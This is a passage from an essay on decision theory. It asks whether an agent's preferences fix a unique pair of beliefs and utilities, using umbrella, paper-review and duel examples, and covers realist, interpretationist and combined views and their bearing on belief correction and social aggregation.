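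Critics have also questioned whether selection always favours intelligence. Thinking uses energy, so an agent that thinks more than it needs to is at a disadvantage. One commenter imagines simple self-replicating probes that spread through space, consuming whatever energy they find. Taylor replied that competition creates many niches, and that having many probes would be of limited use to a side with bad strategy. If the commenter is right, selection still links intelligence with goals, but it does not increase intelligence indefinitely.

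*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists findings that would count against its own argument. These include AI models that keep their literal training targets as they become more capable and their concepts change, and agents with narrow goals that regularly beat intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments.

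## Which pair, if any, describes what the agent really believes and wants?

The original description gives the woman with the umbrella a credence of 0.2 in rain. The reweighted one gives her a credence of 0.5, but on it she cares less about what happens to her when it rains. Both descriptions predict the same choices, before and after any forecast. Realists think at most one description is true, because beliefs and desires are states of a person that help to cause her choices. Interpretationists think the true description is the one that makes most sense of her, given her evidence and circumstances. Others hold that only the combination of probability and utility means anything, so the two descriptions mean the same thing.

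### Beliefs as causes of choices

If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, a theorist can describe her as maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object that this does not show that she really maximises it. One can describe a cash machine as a hard-working bank clerk, but it is not a clerk. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes adopting the beliefs and values of his enemy Moriarty while keeping all his old preferences. A representation theorem would still yield Holmes's old probabilities and utilities, since preferences are its only input.

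A defender of the theorems could define beliefs and utilities as whatever numbers a theorem yields. Meacham and Weisberg answer that decision theory could then no longer be used to advise anyone, because everyone with beliefs and utilities would automatically maximise expected utility. Utility would also include every influence on preference other than belief. If a dieter gave in to a slice of cake, we would have to say that he valued the cake more than his diet, even if he thought he had acted against his own interests.

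Meacham and Weisberg hold that beliefs affect more than choice. Beliefs are also connected to perception, memory and emotion, and an emotion can stop a belief from guiding action. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk. An observer who saw only that choice might conclude that they thought the insect dangerous. Similarly, rain should surprise the woman more if her credence in it is 0.2 than if it is 0.5, even though she makes the same choices in either case. Realists can therefore look for evidence in her surprise, her reports and her brain, although interpreting any of these requires further assumptions.

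This kind of realism could turn out to be false. Meacham and Weisberg are willing to wait for psychologists to establish whether degrees of belief and utilities are viable notions. In Sohn and Jazayeri's experiments, people seemed to keep separate models of the prior and the cost when they timed intervals, but not when they adjusted their hand movements. If most human behaviour were like the hand movements, there might be no separate beliefs and utilities for a realist to discover.

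### A different mind or a different notation?

Realists also have to say which differences between descriptions matter. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, considers several ways to rewrite an agent's credences without changing her preferences. Applied to the umbrella example, with the original utilities, three of them give these results:

| How the theorist writes credences | Rain | Dry weather | Value of carrying | Value of leaving |
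|---|---|---|---|---|
| As probabilities | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6 | 8 |
| Probability times 10 | 2 | 8 | 60 | 80 |
| Probability times 9, plus 1 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 54 | 72 |
| 10 to the power of the probability | 1.58 | 6.31 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

Each row needs a suitable rule for valuing acts. In the third row, which uses an example from the philosopher Lyle Zynda, the theorist multiplies credence by utility in each state and subtracts the utility from the product. Leaving the umbrella is worth 8.2 × 10 − 10 = 72 in dry weather and nothing in rain. In the last row, the theorist raises each credence to the power of the utility and multiplies the results together. Leaving the umbrella has the higher value in every row.

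Elliott argues that all four rows describe the same beliefs. We could measure length on a scale where the length of two rods laid end to end is the product of their lengths rather than the sum, without changing the rods. Credences, like lengths, are not themselves numbers, so the numbers that represent them need not obey the usual laws of probability on every scale.

Reweighting fails Elliott's test for a mere change of notation. Under this test, each new credence must depend only on the old credence, and each new utility only on the old utility. The theorist must also still be able to combine any credences with any utilities. Reweighting turned the umbrella's single utility of 6 into 2.4 in rain and 9.6 in dry weather. No rule for rewriting the number 6 can produce both results, so the reweighted pair describes a woman with a different psychology.

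The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation also fails this test. Eve originally gives rejection and acceptance the same probability, 1/3, but the transformation can change one to 1/6 and the other to 1/2. Elliott's test therefore gives realists a reason to say that equivalent pairs really conflict, but no way to determine which pair is correct.

### Making sense of Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asked what makes a description of someone's mind correct. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, past and present, but nothing about what Karl believes, wants or means. He wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how a real investigator might discover them.

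Lewis thought the answer lay in principles everyone already uses to understand other people. His principle of rationalisation requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, if possible by making his actions maximise expected utility. His principle of charity requires Karl's beliefs to be roughly those our own methods of reasoning would produce from his evidence, and his desires to be roughly those our basic values would produce given his beliefs. Lewis also expected Karl's statements to match his beliefs, unless Karl has a reason to deceive.

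Both descriptions of the woman satisfy rationalisation, but charity can separate them. Suppose she knows that it has rained on one morning in five for years. Most people with that evidence would give rain a probability of about 0.2. In the reweighted pair, she gives it 0.5 and cares about rainy days, relative to dry ones, only a quarter as much as she does in the original pair. An interpreter would need a special reason to attribute both the strange belief and the strange indifference to her.

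The philosopher Donald Davidson held a similar view. Lewis quotes his proposal to interpret a speaker as "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, explain that Davidson rejected Ramsey's method because nobody can offer a person a bet without first understanding her language. Davidson and Lewis both relied on Bolker's theorem instead. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also mention Daniel Dennett, who thinks we project beliefs and desires onto a physical system when we adopt what he calls the intentional stance towards it. Lewis, by contrast, regarded credences and utilities as psychologically real, and differed from the realists mainly over what makes a description of them true.

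Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing decision theory can do what Lewis and Davidson need, because each one leaves several interpretations possible, does not apply to ordinary people, or requires information that the interpreter cannot have. Eve's preferences about her paper illustrate the first problem, since they satisfy Bolker's axioms but still fit many pairs.

We might use the principle of charity to choose between these pairs, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three interpreters with different beliefs, desires and evidence would probably interpret the same person in three different ways. Lewis, who had anticipated something like this, admitted that our standard for what Karl ought to believe is only our opinion, and asked whether it would be better to use an opinion we do not hold. He also accepted that two interpretations might sometimes be equally correct,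 provided that both would be equally correct for any exact physical copy of Karl. His answer is coherent, but it means that some agents may have no single correct pair.

Unusual people are a harder test. Suppose the woman really does give rain a probability of 0.5, for no traceable reason, and cares little about rainy days. An interpreter who follows charity will give her a credence of 0.2, and a realist will say that the interpreter is wrong. Lewis could reply that the interpreter knows every physical fact about her, and that her reactions to rain or the workings of her brain might reveal the odd belief. But if all those facts fitted both descriptions equally well, Lewis would have to say that charity made 0.2 correct, whereas a realist could still call it a mistake.

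In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis said that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", because Karl is not a unique being. The insurance example supports him, since we found the ratio of 81 hard to believe only because of what we know about other people.

### Leaving the two together

Like Rubin's axioms, Nau's theory of choice works without separating probability from utility. It uses states, the strategies available to the agent and payments of money, without Savage's "states of the person" or preferences between impossible acts. Nau doesn't deny that people have beliefs, but the beliefs that an observer can measure are betting rates, which mix credence with the value of money in each state.

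Vladimir Nesov, who proposed drawing events as arrows, goes further. For him, a prior is half of a preference and is no more objective than the utilities that make up the other half. Wei Dai (2009), in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, reports Nesov's observation that two probability functions can represent the same preferences as a probability function and a utility function. Eve's preferences show how this works. Multiply her original probabilities by her original values (0, 1/2 and 1), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

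| | Rejection | Revision | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability times value, rescaled | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average of the two rows above | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Dividing the middle row by the top row gives Eve's original values, apart from their scale. Dividing it by the bottom row gives the values in the equivalent pair where she is more optimistic and more content. A theorist can use either the top or the bottom row as her beliefs, and her preferences don't determine which.

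Someone who holds the combined view can ask a realist what difference the true pair would make if every equivalent pair predicts the same choices. The realist can answer that it would affect the agent's surprise, her fear and what she tells other people. This answer is convincing if experimenters can find something in the agent that tracks her credence while her stakes change, and the timing experiment is some evidence that people do keep credence and stakes separate. The combined view is more attractive for simple creatures and machines, which may contain nothing that tracks credence separately.

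### Why people separate beliefs from values

Dai's essay started a discussion on LessWrong about why people distinguish beliefs from values. He noted that people regard beliefs as more objective than values and more readily call beliefs right or wrong. He wondered whether the distinction might be an accident of human evolution that other rational minds would not share, though he did not claim this was likely.

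Some readers answered that the distinction between beliefs and values is useful. If Eve stored her preferences as two lists of probabilities, she would have to revise both whenever she learned something, but if she stores probabilities and the values of complete outcomes, she needs to revise only the probabilities. A reader who made this point added that a common prior makes it easier to share information, because someone who knows more can tell others how likely she thinks something is instead of giving them all her evidence. Another reader said that beliefs kept separate from values are better components for planning and inference, and that sea slugs do without the distinction because it isn't worth the extra complexity for them.

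These are good reasons for an agent to separate beliefs from values somehow, but they do not determine where to divide them. Baccelli observed that a theorist can reweight everyone's preferences to give them all the same prior. Any such prior would let people share their conclusions, as long as they agreed about what their evidence meant.

Other readers doubted that people make the distinction consistently. One imagined a man who thinks global warming will probably cause no serious problems but supports high taxes on carbon emissions as insurance. Listeners would struggle to understand him, because they expect his opinion about the facts to match his political side.

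Another exchange concerned a dog that barks less after someone pokes it with a hot poker for barking. The dog may value barking less, or it may have learned that barking leads to pain. One reader preferred the second explanation because the dog has always wanted to avoid pain. Another replied that the punishment may simply weaken the connections in the dog's brain that lead to barking, in which case neither description is more accurate.

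### Correcting someone's beliefs

Dai thought the distinction mattered for Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI work out what an idealised humanity would want. The AI would do this partly by replacing people's wrong beliefs with right ones, while treating their values with much more respect. If several belief–utility pairs fit the same people, the result may depend on which pair the AI chooses.

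The umbrella example shows how. Suppose an adviser knows that the correct probability of rain today is 0.5. He replaces the woman's credence with this number, keeps her utilities and works out what she should do:

| Description | Her credence | Corrected credence | EU(carry) | EU(leave) | Adviser's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | carry the umbrella |
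| Reweighted pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | leave it at home |

She has made a mistake under the original description but not under the reweighted one. The adviser could avoid this conflict by giving her evidence instead of a new credence. The forecast of rain in the earlier example multiplied the odds of rain by four under both descriptions, so she carried the umbrella either way. By contrast, setting her credence to 0.5 multiplies the odds by four under the original description but leaves them unchanged under the reweighted one.

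Realists can say that the right recommendation depends on what she actually believes. An interpretationist would consult her evidence and would probably accept the original pair. Someone who thinks that only the combined quantity has meaning can let her learn from evidence, but cannot correct her beliefs separately from her values. Easwaran notes that many philosophers think the fundamental standards for belief come from belief's aim of truth rather than its role in guiding action. If they are right, this restriction is a serious problem, because we could not say whether her credence was accurate without first choosing a pair.

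### An agreement to fight

The choice of pair also affects whether other people should respect an agreement. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen, here called Adam and Ben, who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Either can back down, but if they fight, the loser dies. Each man's utility is 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel and −5 if he loses.

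A man with these utilities will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Adam and Ben each think their own chance is at least 85 per cent, so both want to fight. If they agreed about the odds, at least one of them would back down. They both want to fight only because they disagree about the odds, so their shared willingness is poor evidence that the duel is good for them.

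Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Gilboa and colleagues find this unconvincing when the agreement depends on conflicting beliefs, which they call spurious unanimity. They instead require society to be indifferent between two options when everyone is indifferent and agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that society's probabilities must then be a weighted combination of individual probabilities, and its utilities a weighted combination of individual utilities. With equal weights, society's utility for the duel is −4 whoever wins, so it prefers no duel. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that the duel should be stopped.

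Now suppose Adam and Ben each put their own chance at exactly 85 per cent, and a theorist reweights Ben's beliefs to match Adam's:

| Description of Ben | P(Adam would win) | U(Adam wins) | U(no duel) | U(Ben wins) | EU(duel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.15 | −5 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Reweighted pair | 0.85 | −0.88 | 0 | 5.67 | 0.10 |

Under the reweighted description, Ben knows he will probably die but wants to win so badly that he will take the risk. The two men no longer disagree about the odds, and each expects to gain 0.10 from fighting. A society that added up their utilities would now prefer the duel, although neither man's choice has changed.

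Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, explain why the source of an agreement matters. People generally approve of trade based on different tastes because tastes cannot be wrong, but when trade is based on incompatible beliefs, somebody may be mistaken. An interpretationist can object that hardly anyone would consider his own death so small a loss compared with winning. Anyone who thinks probability and utility have no separate meaning must say there is no fact about whether Adam and Ben's agreement is spurious. This counts against that view, since the difference between a mistaken man and a reckless one seems real and important.

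Shared beliefs may not be enough to justify following an agreement either. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) presents the objection that people may agree on a probability but have different private information. If they pooled that information, they might all change their minds, yet the restricted principle would still require society to follow their original preference.

### What equivalent pairs have in common

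An observer who cannot choose a pair can still attribute whatever every equivalent pair implies. What this includes depends on whether the agent ranks acts, as in Savage's theory, or events, as in Jeffrey's:

| What the observer wants to know | If she ranks acts | If she ranks events |
|---|---|---|
| Which options she prefers | the same in every pair | the same, if she judges acts by how good they would be as news |
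| What she would prefer after learning something | the same in every pair | the same in every pair |
| Which states she treats as impossible | the same, unless she does not care what happens in them | the same in every pair |
| How far one outcome lies between two others | the same within each state | varies |
| Which of two events she thinks more likely | varies | sometimes the same |

When she ranks acts, two pairs give her the same preferences after an observation only if they agree on how likely that observation is in each state, whereas when she ranks events, her ranking already includes those preferences. But a causal decision theorist may choose differently under two pairs that rank those events alike, as the example of the two paths showed.

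If the woman ranks acts and ignores hail, an observer can safely say only that hail makes no difference to her preferences. Elliott lets the new utilities take any value in a state that originally had zero probability, but this works only if the state still has zero probability in the new pair. When the woman ranks events, a state with zero probability keeps it in every pair, because the Jeffrey–Bolker transformation multiplies the old probability by a positive number.

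An observer therefore learns more about an agent's beliefs, but less about her utilities, from a ranking of events than from a ranking of acts. He can work out Eve's credence in a revision, but not where a revision falls between rejection and acceptance on her utility scale. From the other woman's ranking of acts, he can work out where carrying an umbrella falls between her worst and best outcomes, but not how likely she thinks rain is.
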